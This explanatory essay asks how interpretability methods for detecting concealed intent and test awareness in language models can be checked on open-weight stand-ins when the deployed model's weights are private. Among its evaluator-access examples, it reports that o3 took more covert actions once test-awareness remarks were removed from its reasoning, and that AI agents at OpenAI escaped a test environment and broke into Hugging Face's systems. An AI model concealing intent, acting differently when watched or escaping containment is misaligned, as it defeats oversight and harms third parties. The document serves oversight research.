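# Testing interpretability methods on open-weight models in place of the deployed model

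## What does it mean to test an interpretability method on a stand-in model?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained model, whereas other kinds of testing look only at what the model writes. A language model produces each word through a long chain of arithmetic, and interpretability researchers try to read information from the intermediate results, such as whether the model has detected that it is being tested. Developers have begun to offer such readings as safety evidence. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that the company used in its pre-deployment audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

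Most of these methods need the model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their leading models private. Other models, such as Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them and inspect or change their weights. An outside reviewer who wants to check a developer's method can therefore run it on one of these. The *deployed model* is the proprietary model that the developer's claim is about. The *stand-in model*, which some papers call a surrogate, is the open-weight model on which the reviewer tests the method.

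### One report, three claims

Suppose a developer has a method for detecting concealed intent in its deployed model, meaning that the model is working toward something that its answer hides. The developer runs the method on 10,000 test conversations, finds none, and cites this as a reason to think the model is safe. A reviewer without access to that model's weights builds the same method on Llama or Qwen. The method works there, picking out the conversations in which the reviewer knows that the model is hiding something.

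The developer's report makes a *method claim*, that the technique measures concealed intent in some stated class of models, and a *model claim*, that the technique, applied to the deployed model, found no concealed intent in those 10,000 conversations. It leads up to a *safety claim*, that the deployed model is acceptably safe with respect to deception. The safety claim needs the most support, because a model can do harm without concealing anything and the test conversations may differ greatly from real use.

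The reviewer's success on Qwen bears directly on the method claim. To get from there to the model claim, the reviewer needs a *linking assumption*, a premise about how the stand-in resembles the deployed model. If a detector gives no hits in n independent samples, the 95% upper limit on the rate of hits is about 3/n, or 0.03% for 10,000 conversations. If the detector catches only a share s of the real cases, the limit on the rate of real cases is 0.03% divided by s. That is about 3 cases in 10,000 when s is 95%, and 30 when s is 10%. When s is zero, the lack of hits puts no limit on real cases. The calculation needs the value of s in the deployed model, but the reviewer has measured it in Qwen, so the limit depends on the linking assumption.

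False alarms also matter. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites a study of detectors that caught 95 to 99% of strategically deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. At that setting, 10,000 honest conversations would produce about 100 alarms. If a developer reports none, a reviewer would want to know whether it has a better detector, set a much stricter threshold (which lowers s), or looked at the alarms and dismissed them.

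The developer examines the inside of the model because, as Seth and Sankarapu argue, a model that hides a property during testing leaves the same record of behaviour as a model that never had it. Running more conversations of the same kind doesn't help distinguish the two.

### What the method needs from the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a running list of numbers, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads from and adds to. A layer that receives the list h outputs h + f(h), where f is the function the layer computes. The list has 3,584 entries in Qwen 2.5 7B and 8,192 in Llama 3.3 70B. The numbers the model computes while processing a text are its *activations*. Unlike the weights, they change from one text to the next. Some methods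 also need *gradients*, which measure how much an output would change if an activation or a weight changed slightly.

Some tools only read activations:

- A *probe* is a simple classifier that someone trains on activations with known labels. In its commonest form it computes w·h + b and turns the result into a probability; the list of numbers w is then a *direction*, which the researcher takes to represent the property. The reviewer in the example would collect Qwen's activations from honest and concealing conversations, fit w and b, and score new conversations with them.
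- A *lens* translates an intermediate activation into the model's vocabulary. The simplest kind, the logit lens, sends the residual stream at some middle layer straight to the model's own output step and lists the words that come out on top (the Jacobian lens is a more recent relative).

A probe can succeed for a dull reason. Perhaps the concealing conversations in the training set were longer, or mentioned money more often, and w has latched on to that. Even a probe that tracks the right thing may track information that plays no part in the model's behaviour. For this reason researchers also intervene, changing the activations while the model is running:

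- *Steering* adds a direction to the residual stream, so that h becomes h + αv, with α setting the strength. If pushing along the supposed concealment direction makes the model conceal more, the direction has some causal hold on the behaviour.
- *Ablation* takes something out, for example by subtracting from h its component along v. If the model conceals just as much afterwards, then either v was not what drove the behaviour or the model has another route to it.
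- *Patching* copies an activation from one run of the model into another run with a different prompt. The researcher then looks at whether the output follows the copied activation or the new prompt.

An ordinary commercial API, the interface through which customers send text to a model, supports none of this because it returns only text and sometimes the probabilities of the output tokens. The reviewer can still do *attribution* in the plain sense of removing one part of the prompt and measuring how the output changes, because that takes only inputs and outputs. But the reviewer cannot obtain h for a probe or add v inside the model.

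Developers have reasons to restrict access to a model's activations and gradients. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that this access makes it easier to reverse-engineer the model, possibly even to recover its weights. They also think developers can reduce the risk a good deal, for instance by letting evaluators run interpretability tools through a special interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

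### The access that outside evaluators have had

Charnock and colleagues sort access into three levels, each of which includes the ones before it. They wrote the levels with the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in mind, which calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term.

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | Enough to fit a probe? |
|---|---|---|
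| AL1, black-box | Query it before release, see its written reasoning, try earlier checkpoints and versions without safety training, switch input and output filters off | No |
| AL2, grey-box | Also fine-tune it on custom data, change how it samples words, see token probabilities and the filters' responses | No |
| AL3, white-box | Also view and change activations, use gradients, fine-tune with a custom training objective, inspect the filters directly | Yes |

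The line between AL2 and AL3 is slightly unclear. Charnock and colleagues count some access to internal activations as grey-box access in their general taxonomy, but in their list of access levels, activations appear only at AL3. By that list, an evaluator at AL2 could retrain the deployed model on new data but still be unable to run the method from the example. The levels also differ in how much the developer tells the evaluator about training and safeguards, and in how long the evaluator has, which is at least 20 business days at AL1 and AL2 and longer at AL3. In practice, outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less.

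Charnock and colleagues wrote that, as of January 2026, external evaluators had not piloted white-box access on any closed model. The evidence for its usefulness came from open models. Evaluators have been asking for it since. In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues that it can no longer trust tests that look only at outputs, because models increasingly recognise tests. When Apollo and OpenAI deleted remarks about being tested from the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3, the model's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Apollo also cites Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview, in which the model's written reasoning mentioned a test in 0.8% of cases, while tools that read activations put unspoken awareness of a test at 6.5%. Apollo proposes that when a developer's own evaluation relied on activations or steering,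 its external evaluators should get equivalent access.

Outside evaluators gained more access in the autumn of 2026, though mostly of other kinds. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. It is unclear from that phrase whether the team can record activations. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations that would work within the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

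Goodfire's part is the clearest public case of outsiders working on the internals of a closed model. According to the announcement, quoted at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire will embed interpretability researchers and "analyze model internals". The work is mainly meant to help OpenAI's own researchers monitor and debug training runs, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz writes that this "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work", and it falls short of an independent check on a published safety claim.

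The other three have different jobs. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. OpenAI's list of what they can access includes unreleased models, training checkpoints, training data and monitoring records. The list does not mention activations by name, but OpenAI promises the tools that independent testing needs. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment evaluations. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors' access has "very narrow scopes".

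Even investigators working on site may never see a model's activations. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, then spent six days on site. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, reports that they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and that the word "activation" does not appear in METR's 91-page report. METR could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too. Developers can also refuse access, since it is largely voluntary. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. So most reviewers can still run the method only on a stand-in.

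### Reproducing, transferring, explaining

People do several quite different things with a stand-in, and the phrase "it works on Llama too" could describe any of them.

The reviewer in the example *reproduces* the method. They take only the recipe from the developer, then collect activations from Qwen, fit a new probe to them and test it on Qwen. The reviewer learns whether the recipe yields a working detector in a model that the developer did not choose.

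*Transfer* means using a probe or direction found in one model on another model. The developer might share the numbers w from its own probe for the reviewer to try on Qwen, or agree to try the reviewer's probe on the deployed model. This usually can't be done directly, because a direction with 8,192 entries doesn't fit a residual stream with 3,584, so someone must first build a map between the two spaces. Even in models of equal width, the same entry may not represent the same thing. A successful transfer is evidence that the two models represent concealment in related ways. Training a separate probe that does well in each model doesn't provide this evidence, since each probe could have found a representation peculiar to its model.

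A reviewer can also use the stand-in to explain the deployed model's behaviour. Suppose the deployed model gives an evasive answer and Llama gives much the same one. The reviewer traces the cause inside Llama, perhaps by patching, and offers it as the reason for the deployed model's answer. This involves no exchange of probes and may not involve the developer's method. The explanation depends on the assumption that two models that give the same answer do so for the same reason.

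### Tools that developers release for open models

Reproduction has become easier because developers themselves now publish interpretability tools for open-weight models. One example is the method in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, which puts outsiders in much the same position as the invented reviewer. The method starts with three copies of a language model. The first stays unchanged and supplies activations, the second learns to turn an activation into text, and the third learns to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the second and third copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The idea is that if the activation can be recovered from the text, the text must contain much of the activation's information.

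Using this method, Anthropic found signs of test awareness in Claude on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations from users who had opted in. These are claims about Claude itself, and nobody outside Anthropic can re-run the measurements. Recorded activations alone would not be enough to follow the published recipe, which requires the weights of the model under study. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) explains that the second and third models start out as copies of that model.

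In May 2026 Anthropic released the training code and trained autoencoders for "several open models", which its announcement doesn't name. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Natural Language Autoencoders* (instagraham, 2026) lists them as Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Llama 3.3 70B, and links to the files. Another commenter there says the Qwen team has its own toolkit for its models. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, announced the accompanying collaboration with Neuronpedia, a website that hosts an interactive version.

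With the finished autoencoders, a reviewer can skip the most compute-intensive step, reinforcement learning on two copies of a language model. Anthropic warns that the explanations are sometimes wrong and may mention phrases that were never in the text. A reviewer can count how often such phrases appear on Qwen or Llama by comparing each explanation with the prompt. Mistakes about the model's reasoning are harder to catch because there is no text to compare them with, and Anthropic looks for support from independent methods before it fully trusts a finding about that reasoning.

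## What does a success or a failure on an open model tell us about the deployed one?

Suppose the reviewer's probe for concealed intent works on Qwen. To get from that result to the developer's report about its own model takes five steps:

1. The method works on the stand-in model.
2. The stand-in resembles the deployed model in the respects that the method depends on.
3. So the method works on the deployed model.
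4. The developer applied the method correctly to the deployed model.
5. So the developer's reading of the deployed model is true.

The experiment on Qwen directly tests only whether the method works on the stand-in. It does not directly test the linking assumption that Qwen resembles the deployed model, because the reviewer can look inside only Qwen. It also does not show whether the developer applied the method correctly, which depends on which layer its staff read, where they set the threshold, and whether they tuned the probe on the same conversations they later reported. Working with Qwen may show the reviewer how easy it is to get these choices wrong. If reading the activations two layers too early halves the number of cases the probe catches, the reviewer has a good reason to ask which layer the developer used, though only the developer can answer.

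The reviewer should also define "works" before running any tests. One possible standard is that the probe catches at least 80% of concealing conversations and flags at most 1% of honest ones. A probe that just meets this standard on the deployed model still misses a fifth of concealing conversations. So even if every step holds, the developer can claim at most that concealment is rare in conversations like the ones it tested.

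Not every reviewer needs all five steps. *Exemplary and Surrogate Models* describes two ways biologists use an organism. It can serve as an example of a larger group, as zebrafish do for vertebrates, or as a substitute for one particular species, as rodents do for humans in medical research. These uses call for different choices of organism and support different conclusions. A reviewer checking a method claim about transformers in general can treat Qwen as one example, and would do well to add models unlike it. To support a model claim, the reviewer has to treat Qwen as a substitute for the deployed model, so it matters how alike the two are.

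### What the two models would have to share

Two systems can differ in several ways, some more serious than others. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, a paper on predicting how a policy tested in one place will do in another, describes three levels at which populations can differ. They may have different amounts of a factor that changes the policy's effect. For example, smaller classes may help pupils more where teachers are better, and one town may have better teachers. The same factor may also act with a different strength in the two places, or even in the opposite direction. Or the causal pathway may exist in only one of them. Economists can correct for a difference in amounts by reweighting their results, but Khosrowi points out that this is useful only if the populations don't also differ at the other two levels.

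The same problems can arise with a probe for concealed intent. The deployed model may conceal things less often than Qwen does, or about other subjects. It may represent concealment along a direction, as Qwen does, but with a weaker signal, so a threshold chosen on Qwen would miss most cases. A developer with enough labelled examples can deal with both problems by refitting the probe and resetting the threshold on its own model. But refitting won't help if the deployed model has no such direction in the layers that the recipe covers.

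Which similarities between models matter also depends on the method. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) studied *attention heads*, the components that let a transformer bring in information from earlier tokens. The study used four sizes of a small open model called Pythia, with nine versions of each size trained from different random seeds. Heads that attend to the immediately preceding token tended to emerge at around the same point in training, after roughly 1,000 steps, but their position in the network varied more, especially between sizes. A method that always reads layer 12 relies on position, so it could fail on a model where a method that searches every layer would succeed.

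### A worked example with probabilities

An invented calculation shows how much the linking assumption contributes. Before running the test, a reviewer assigns a probability to each of four possibilities. The "related" column gives the probabilities for a reviewer who thinks the models are alike enough that success on one makes success on the other more likely. The "independent" column is for a reviewer who thinks the result on one model doesn't affect the probability of success on the other.

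| | Related | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Method works on both models | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Works on the deployed model only | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Works on the stand-in only | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Works on neither | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| **Chance that it works on the deployed model:** | | |
| before the test | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| after a success on the stand-in | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| after a failure on the stand-in | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Suppose the models are related, and the method has a 0.4 chance of working on both, a 0.2 chance of working only on the deployed model, and a 0.1 chance of working only on the stand-in. Its overall chance of working is then 0.6 on the deployed model and 0.5 on the stand-in. A success on the stand-in rules out the two cases in which the method fails there, and raises the probability for the deployed model to 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. A failure lowers it to 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If the results are independent but the starting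 probabilities are the same, the probability for the deployed model is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 after either a success or a failure, so the test doesn't change it.

The experiment and its result are the same in both columns. The difference comes entirely from the correlation between the two models, which the experiment does not measure. In general, a success on the stand-in changes the probability for the deployed model by

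(P(both) − P(deployed) × P(stand-in)) / P(stand-in).

The numerator is the *covariance*, which is zero when the results are independent. For the related models it is 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1, and dividing by 0.5 gives the rise of 0.2. Two reviewers could agree on the starting figures of 0.6 and 0.5 and still disagree after a success. One who believes that the method never works on the stand-in without also working on the deployed model would raise the deployed model's figure to 1.0. Another could lower it to 0.2 without contradiction, but only by thinking that success on the stand-in counts against the method, which would be odd. Testing Qwen on more conversations would make both reviewers surer of whether the method works on Qwen, but it would not bring their estimates for the deployed model any closer.

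A failure on the open model lowers the probability that the method works on the deployed one by the same covariance divided by the chance of failure, so the less expected result always moves the estimate more. Suppose the reviewer picks an easy test, which the method has a 0.9 chance of passing on the open model. The probability that the method works on both models is 0.58, on the deployed model only 0.02, on the open model only 0.32, and on neither 0.08. A success then raises the probability that it works on the deployed model from 0.6 to just 0.64, whereas a failure cuts it to 0.2. A developer that chooses the open model and the examples for its own demonstration may well be presenting an easy test.

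A method can also fail on the open model even if it works on the deployed one. For example, some methods ask a model to report on its own internal state, which a small open model may be unable to do. The more likely the reviewer thinks it is that a method works only on the deployed model, the less a failure on the open model counts against the developer.

### Why ten related stand-ins are not ten tests

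Testing on more stand-ins helps, though by less than their number suggests. With the figures for related models, the method has a 67% chance of working on the stand-in if it works on the deployed model (0.4/0.6), and a 25% chance if it doesn't (0.1/0.4). A success on the stand-in is therefore 2.67 times as likely if the method works on the deployed model, so it multiplies the odds that the method works there by 2.67. Those odds start at 1.5 to 1. One success raises them to 4 to 1, the 0.8 probability in the table. A second success, on another stand-in with the same link to the deployed model, raises them to 10.7 to 1, or a probability of 0.91. After ten successes, they are about 27,000 to 1.

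This multiplication assumes that the stand-ins have nothing relevant in common beyond what each shares with the deployed model. Suppose all ten are versions of Qwen, so similar that whatever works on one works on the rest. Once the method has succeeded on one, the other nine successes are certain whether or not it works on the deployed model, so the probability stays at 0.8. Five versions of Qwen and five of Llama would count as two tests, and success on all ten would raise the probability to 0.91. If the method worked on every Qwen and failed on every Llama, the two results would nearly cancel out, and the probability would be 0.64.

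Real open models fall somewhere between copies and independent tests, so odds of 27,000 to 1 are not credible. Most are transformers trained on overlapping web text. If the method depends on something that all ten have and the deployed model lacks, ten successes will not reveal the problem. The reviewer can't treat them as a random sample either. Trott observes that the field has no clear principles for what would make a sample of language models representative. Companies also choose which models to release, and their reasons for keeping one closed, such as its greater capability, may be what makes it different from the open ones.

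One way pharmacologists generalise from animals to people is to count the species in which a result holds. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* lists this as one of four strategies, and argues that a strategy is more reliable the more directly it establishes that the mechanisms are similar in animals and people.

### Claims that need no linking assumption

Some useful conclusions concern only the method or the stand-in, so the reviewer can reach them without knowing anything about the deployed model.

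Testing on an open model can show whether the published description is complete enough for an outsider to rebuild the method. If a reviewer's probe works on Qwen without private advice from the developer, the description is complete enough, at least for Qwen. A failure is harder to interpret. The developer may have left out a detail, the reviewer may have made a mistake, or Qwen may lack what the probe is meant to detect.

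The reviewer can also check whether the probe does better than a simpler method, such as a classifier that reads only the text of the answer. If the classifier catches as many of Qwen's concealing conversations with no more false alarms, looking inside the model added nothing on that test. The developer may reply that its own model hides things better than Qwen, so text alone would not be enough there. That could be true, but the developer would have to support this further claim about the deployed model.

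A single clear failure refutes the claim that a method works on every transformer. The developer can still make a narrower claim, for instance that the method works on models above a certain size. The reviewer should then ask whether the developer had evidence for that limit before the failure or chose it afterward to exclude the failure.

Tests on a stand-in can also show that a confound is possible. Suppose the probe does well on Qwen until the reviewer matches the honest and concealing conversations for length, and then does no better than chance. Following the recipe can therefore produce a length detector that passes the recipe's own tests. The developer's probe may not be one, but good results on those tests no longer rule it out. The developer can check by repeating the length-matched comparison on its own model.

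### The extrapolator's circle

Biomedical researchers have long argued over their own linking assumption, from animals to humans, because they do many things to rats that they may not do to people. *Causal Disanalogy I*, a chapter of LaFollette and Shanks's (1996) book on animal experimentation, sets out when a test on an animal can predict a result in humans. The animal must share causal properties with humans, these properties must be causally connected to the property the researcher wants to predict, and there must be "no causally relevant disanalogies" between the animal and humans.

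LaFollette and Shanks think researchers rarely have grounds for assuming that there are no such disanalogies. Evolution produces different ways of doing the same job, so two species with similar functions may have quite different mechanisms. An organism's systems also interlock, so a small difference in one can change how the others respond. LaFollette and Shanks call the inference from rats to humans "doubly probabilistic" because some percentage of the rats react to a substance, and it is uncertain whether that percentage has any bearing on humans. A reviewer has the same two kinds of uncertainty about a detection rate measured on Qwen. Testing more conversations reduces the uncertainty about Qwen, but not about whether the result applies to the deployed model.

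A researcher who studies an animal in place of humans would have to study humans to find out whether the two differ in relevant ways, and the animal was supposed to make that unnecessary. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the *extrapolator's circle* in his book *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Trott's review of the book, *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, quotes Steel's question of how anyone could know that the stand-in and the target are relevantly similar "without already knowing the causal relationship in the target". For a reviewer assessing a probe tested on Qwen, the target is the deployed model. To know that Qwen is a suitable stand-in, the reviewer would have to know how the deployed model represents concealed intent, and someone who knew that could test the probe directly on the deployed model.

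Steel finds *simple induction* inadequate as a basis for extrapolation. This is the rule of assuming that results carry over unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. Trott notes that it makes extrapolation easiest to justify where people know least, since someone who knows little about two systems also knows of few differences between them. For example, the less a developer published about a proprietary model, the easier it would be to justify applying results from Qwen to it.

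### Steel's reply, and whether a reviewer can use it

Steel's answer is *comparative process tracing*. The researcher works out the causal chain in the animal, picks the stages where animals and humans are most likely to differ in a way that matters, and compares only those stages.

Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a mould poison that causes cancer in rats but, as far as researchers could tell, not in mice. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer by itself. Researchers could not ethically dose people to find out whether humans are more like rats or mice, so they compared how the three species process the poison. The early phase of metabolism is similar in all three, but in the next phase mice neutralise the poison very effectively, while rats and humans do not. In rat liver cells the poison also binds to DNA and causes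 a characteristic mutation, which researchers saw in human cells in the laboratory too. These similarities made the rat a better model for humans than the mouse.

The researchers did not need to trace the whole chain in humans, because some stages are bottlenecks. As Khosrowi explains, if all of the poison's influence on cancer must pass through one late stage, and the poison affects that stage in human cells, then no earlier difference between the species has blocked it. Khosrowi adds that another philosopher, Julian Reiss, doubts whether even this case escaped the circle.

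A reviewer with ordinary API access can't copy the procedure, because they can't examine any part of the deployed model's interior. The aflatoxin researchers could examine part of their target, human cells in a dish. Khosrowi illustrates the limit with malaria. Suppose free bed nets reduced infections in one region, and a health agency wants to know whether they would do the same in another, where people might use them as fishing nets. If nobody there has ever received a net, the agency can't learn from existing data from that region whether people would hang them properly. In the reviewer's case, the relevant events have already happened, since the deployed model computes activations in every conversation, but any record of them is on the developer's servers.

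Agreement between the answers of an open and a closed model is at best indirect evidence about their activations. A reviewer could treat the deployed model's answers as the late stage to compare, since they come after the activations in the chain and anyone with API access can see them. But Steel's logic allows researchers to ignore earlier differences that have no effect at the bottleneck, which is fine if the question is whether a poison causes cancer. A probe reads one of the earlier stages, so a difference there can ruin it even if both models write the same answer. Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, another review of Steel's book, makes a related objection that applies to probes because the mechanism is what matters for them. Several mechanisms can produce the same data, so a researcher who has shown that a cause operates in the target hasn't yet shown by what mechanism.

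Steel's conclusion is also weaker than the one the reviewer needs. As Russo explains, Steel's theorem assumes that the cause does not increase the effect by one route and reduce it by another. Under that assumption, if some humans have the mechanism intact, the researcher may conclude that the substance promotes cancer in humans, but not by how much. Probes that catch 10% and 95% of concealing conversations both respond to concealment, but a lack of hits is much weaker evidence from the first. The assumption may also fail. A model that is hiding something might write more blandly, and if bland writing lowers the probe's score, the two effects would partly cancel.

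Comparative process tracing can still help the reviewer decide what to request. The reviewer can list the points at which Qwen and the deployed model are most likely to differ, such as the layers where information about intent appears or the changes that post-training made there. The reviewer can then ask the developer for measurements only at those points, which is a much smaller request than access to the weights. For the bed nets, Khosrowi similarly suggests testing the insecticide on mosquitoes from the new region and asking people there what they would do with a net. Khosrowi also warns that people may misreport when they have an incentive to, and a developer selling a model has such an incentive.

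The philosophers Pérez-González and Iranzo (2021) argue in *Assessing the role of evidence of mechanisms in causal extrapolation* that extrapolation does not require evidence about mechanisms. If they are right, a long record of the method working on many models might serve instead, even if nobody could explain why it worked. But outsiders can build such a record only on open models, and they would still need a reason to extend it to a closed one.

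### How laboratories handle the same problem

Analytical chemists have an easier version of this problem. A hospital laboratory doesn't know in advance how much glucose a patient's blood contains, so it tests its instruments on *reference materials*, whose content is already known. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, requires more than this. According to the Eurachem/CITAC guide *Quality in Analytical Chemistry* (2026), a laboratory must verify that it can achieve the required performance before it puts any method into use. If it developed the method itself, modified a standard one, or is using one outside its original scope, it must also *validate* the method, which means showing through systematic study that it is fit for its purpose.

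The material that contains the substance, such as blood or soil, is the *matrix*. The guide tells laboratories to establish a method's working range, meaning the concentrations it measures acceptably, for each matrix in its scope. It also says that the smallest detectable amount is likely to differ between types of sample. If we think of the model as the matrix and concealed intent as the substance, then applying a probe recipe developed on Qwen to the deployed model means using a method in a new matrix. A reviewer should therefore not assume that the probe will catch the same share of cases in the deployed model as in Qwen.

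Reference materials can mislead, too. Manufacturers often process them to make them last longer, and an instrument may respond differently to the processed material than to a patient's blood, even if both contain the same amount of glucose. A material that avoids this problem is *commutable*. Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025) explain in *Commutability study on three CRMs* that equal amounts of the substance in a commutable material and in routine samples produce the same response in different measuring systems. They stress that a material can be commutable for one pair of measuring procedures and not for another.

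*Commutability of external quality assessment materials for point‐of‐care glucose testing* gives an idea of how often the problem arises. It compared three kinds of material with patient samples on five portable glucose meters. Homemade whole-blood samples, at three concentrations, were commutable on three or four of the five meters. Commercial control materials and pooled human serum were non-commutable or gave inconclusive results on all five.

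Chemists can only discover this by measuring real samples alongside the reference material. In *Commutability assessment of new standard reference materials*, a study of vitamin D tests, each laboratory received the reference materials and serum from 50 individual donors. One way to analyse such data is to plot the donors' results from one procedure against those from another and draw the band in which 95% of further samples should fall. The reference material passes if it falls inside that band. *Exploring the standardization of human nasal antibody measurements* applied this check with 30 nasal swabs. Two candidate standards passed, but serum samples at the higher concentration fell well outside the band, so a laboratory that used serum as its standard could have misjudged the swabs.

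In these terms, the reviewer has a reference material but no patient samples. Qwen, with conversations that the reviewer has labelled, is good for testing whether the recipe can work at all. The equivalent of the donors' serum would be activations recorded from the deployed model in conversations where someone knows whether it was concealing anything. Only the developer, or an evaluator with white-box access, can record those. Even their job would be harder than a chemist's, because glucose is the same molecule in every sample and a reference procedure can establish how much of it a patient's blood contains. No such procedure exists for concealed intent, and nobody yet knows whether the state that the probe identifies in Qwen exists in the deployed model at all.

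Chemists also repeat the check when a material changes. *Recommendations for assessing commutability of a replacement batch* (Deprez, Johansen and colleagues, 2025) gives advice for when a producer replaces one batch of a reference material with another. A new version of a deployed model can differ from the old one far more than two batches of serum differ, so a developer that established that the method works on one version would have to check again on the next.

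## How does an outside reviewer reproduce a developer's method?

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The paper introduces the *Jacobian lens*, a tool for reading concepts that a model is using but has not written, and reports experiments with it on Claude. In some of them, the researchers used the lens to look for hidden deception or unspoken awareness of a test, so a developer could well cite it in a safety claim. Within five months, outsiders had rebuilt the lens on Qwen, Gemma, GPT-2 and other open models. Their results ranged from close agreement to complete failure.

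### How the Jacobian lens works

The new lens extends the logit lens. A transformer normally predicts the next token from its final residual stream. It rescales the stream (norm) and multiplies it by a matrix W_U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens does the same with the residual stream h_l at an earlier layer l:

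logit lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U · norm(h_l))

This works only if layer l already stores a concept along the direction that the output step uses for it, which is often not the case. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites evidence that the logit lens is unreliable in early layers and fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

The Jacobian lens adds a translation from layer l to the last layer L. To build and use it, a researcher:

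1. runs the model on a text and picks a token position t;
2. computes how a tiny change to each entry of h_l at position t would change each entry of the final residual stream, at t and at every later position t′. These effects form a square matrix, the *Jacobian* ∂h_L,t′/∂h_l,t;
3. averages the Jacobians over positions and over many prompts (Anthropic used 1,000) to get one matrix per layer, J_l;
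4. multiplies a new activation h by J_l, which estimates what h contributes to the final layer;
5. sends the result through the usual output step, softmax(W_U · norm(J_l h)), and lists the top tokens.

If J_l is the identity matrix, the translation leaves every vector unchanged and the result is the logit lens. The two lenses also agree at the last layer, where there is nothing left to translate.

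In a toy model whose residual stream has only two entries, the output step maps the first entry to "France" and the second to "the". Layer 20 stores France in the second entry, and later layers swap the entries, so an activation of (0, 3) at layer 20 means France. The logit lens applies the output step directly to (0, 3) and gives "the". The Jacobian lens includes a learned estimate of the swap, so it first turns (0, 3) into (3, 0) and then gives "France".

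The averaging matters because a transformer is nonlinear, so its Jacobian differs from prompt to prompt. Averaging keeps effects that recur across prompts and cancels others. If the later layers added the second entry to the first on half the prompts and subtracted it on the other half, the average would be zero and the lens would miss France.

The lens also supplies directions for interventions. Each token's row of W_U J_l is a direction in layer l, and steering along it makes the model more likely to output that token. For example, the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is" refers to France, which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. A researcher can swap the France component of the activations for a China component and see whether the answer changes from Paris to Beijing. Anthropic uses the term *J-space* for the part of an activation that a few such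 directions can reconstruct.

### Four claims to test separately

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment before publication. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, cover neuroscience, consciousness and interpretability. The interpretability part is by Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind and divides the paper into four claims:

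- The scientific claim is that models have a "cognitive space" where they store some intermediate results while computing a token. Nanda is persuaded.
- The methodological claim is that both lenses can find this space and the Jacobian lens does it better. He accepts this too, but finds it less interesting.
- The pragmatic claim is that the lens is useful in practice, for example in alignment audits. He is "somewhat persuaded", and expects it to suggest hypotheses rather than confirm them.
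- The philosophical claim is that the space resembles the *global workspace* of neuroscience, a limited store whose contents many brain processes can use. He takes no strong position.

The division helps a reviewer because different experiments test different claims. A successful France swap on Qwen would support the scientific claim, but it wouldn't measure how often the lens would catch a deceptive answer. A safety claim depends mostly on the pragmatic claim, and for that claim Nanda expects many false positives and sees no guarantee that the lens flags everything important. Some of the evidence for the pragmatic claim also comes from models that Anthropic deliberately trained to misbehave.

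### Nanda's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B

Anthropic gave Nanda an advance draft, and he worked with two researchers in training, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. They fitted the lens on 25 prompts of 128 tokens each. They skipped the first four tokens of each prompt, whose activations are unusually large, and measured effects on the second-to-last layer instead of the last.

Using fewer prompts saves a lot of computation. Each backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients, yields one row of the Jacobian. Qwen 3.6 27B has 5,120 entries in its residual stream, so 25 prompts take 128,000 passes and 1,000 prompts would take over 5 million. Nanda points to Anthropic's finding that 10 prompts do almost as well as 1,000. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) supports this with a Qwen model that handles both images and text, where the layer-by-layer pattern from 100 prompts closely resembled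 the one from 1,000.

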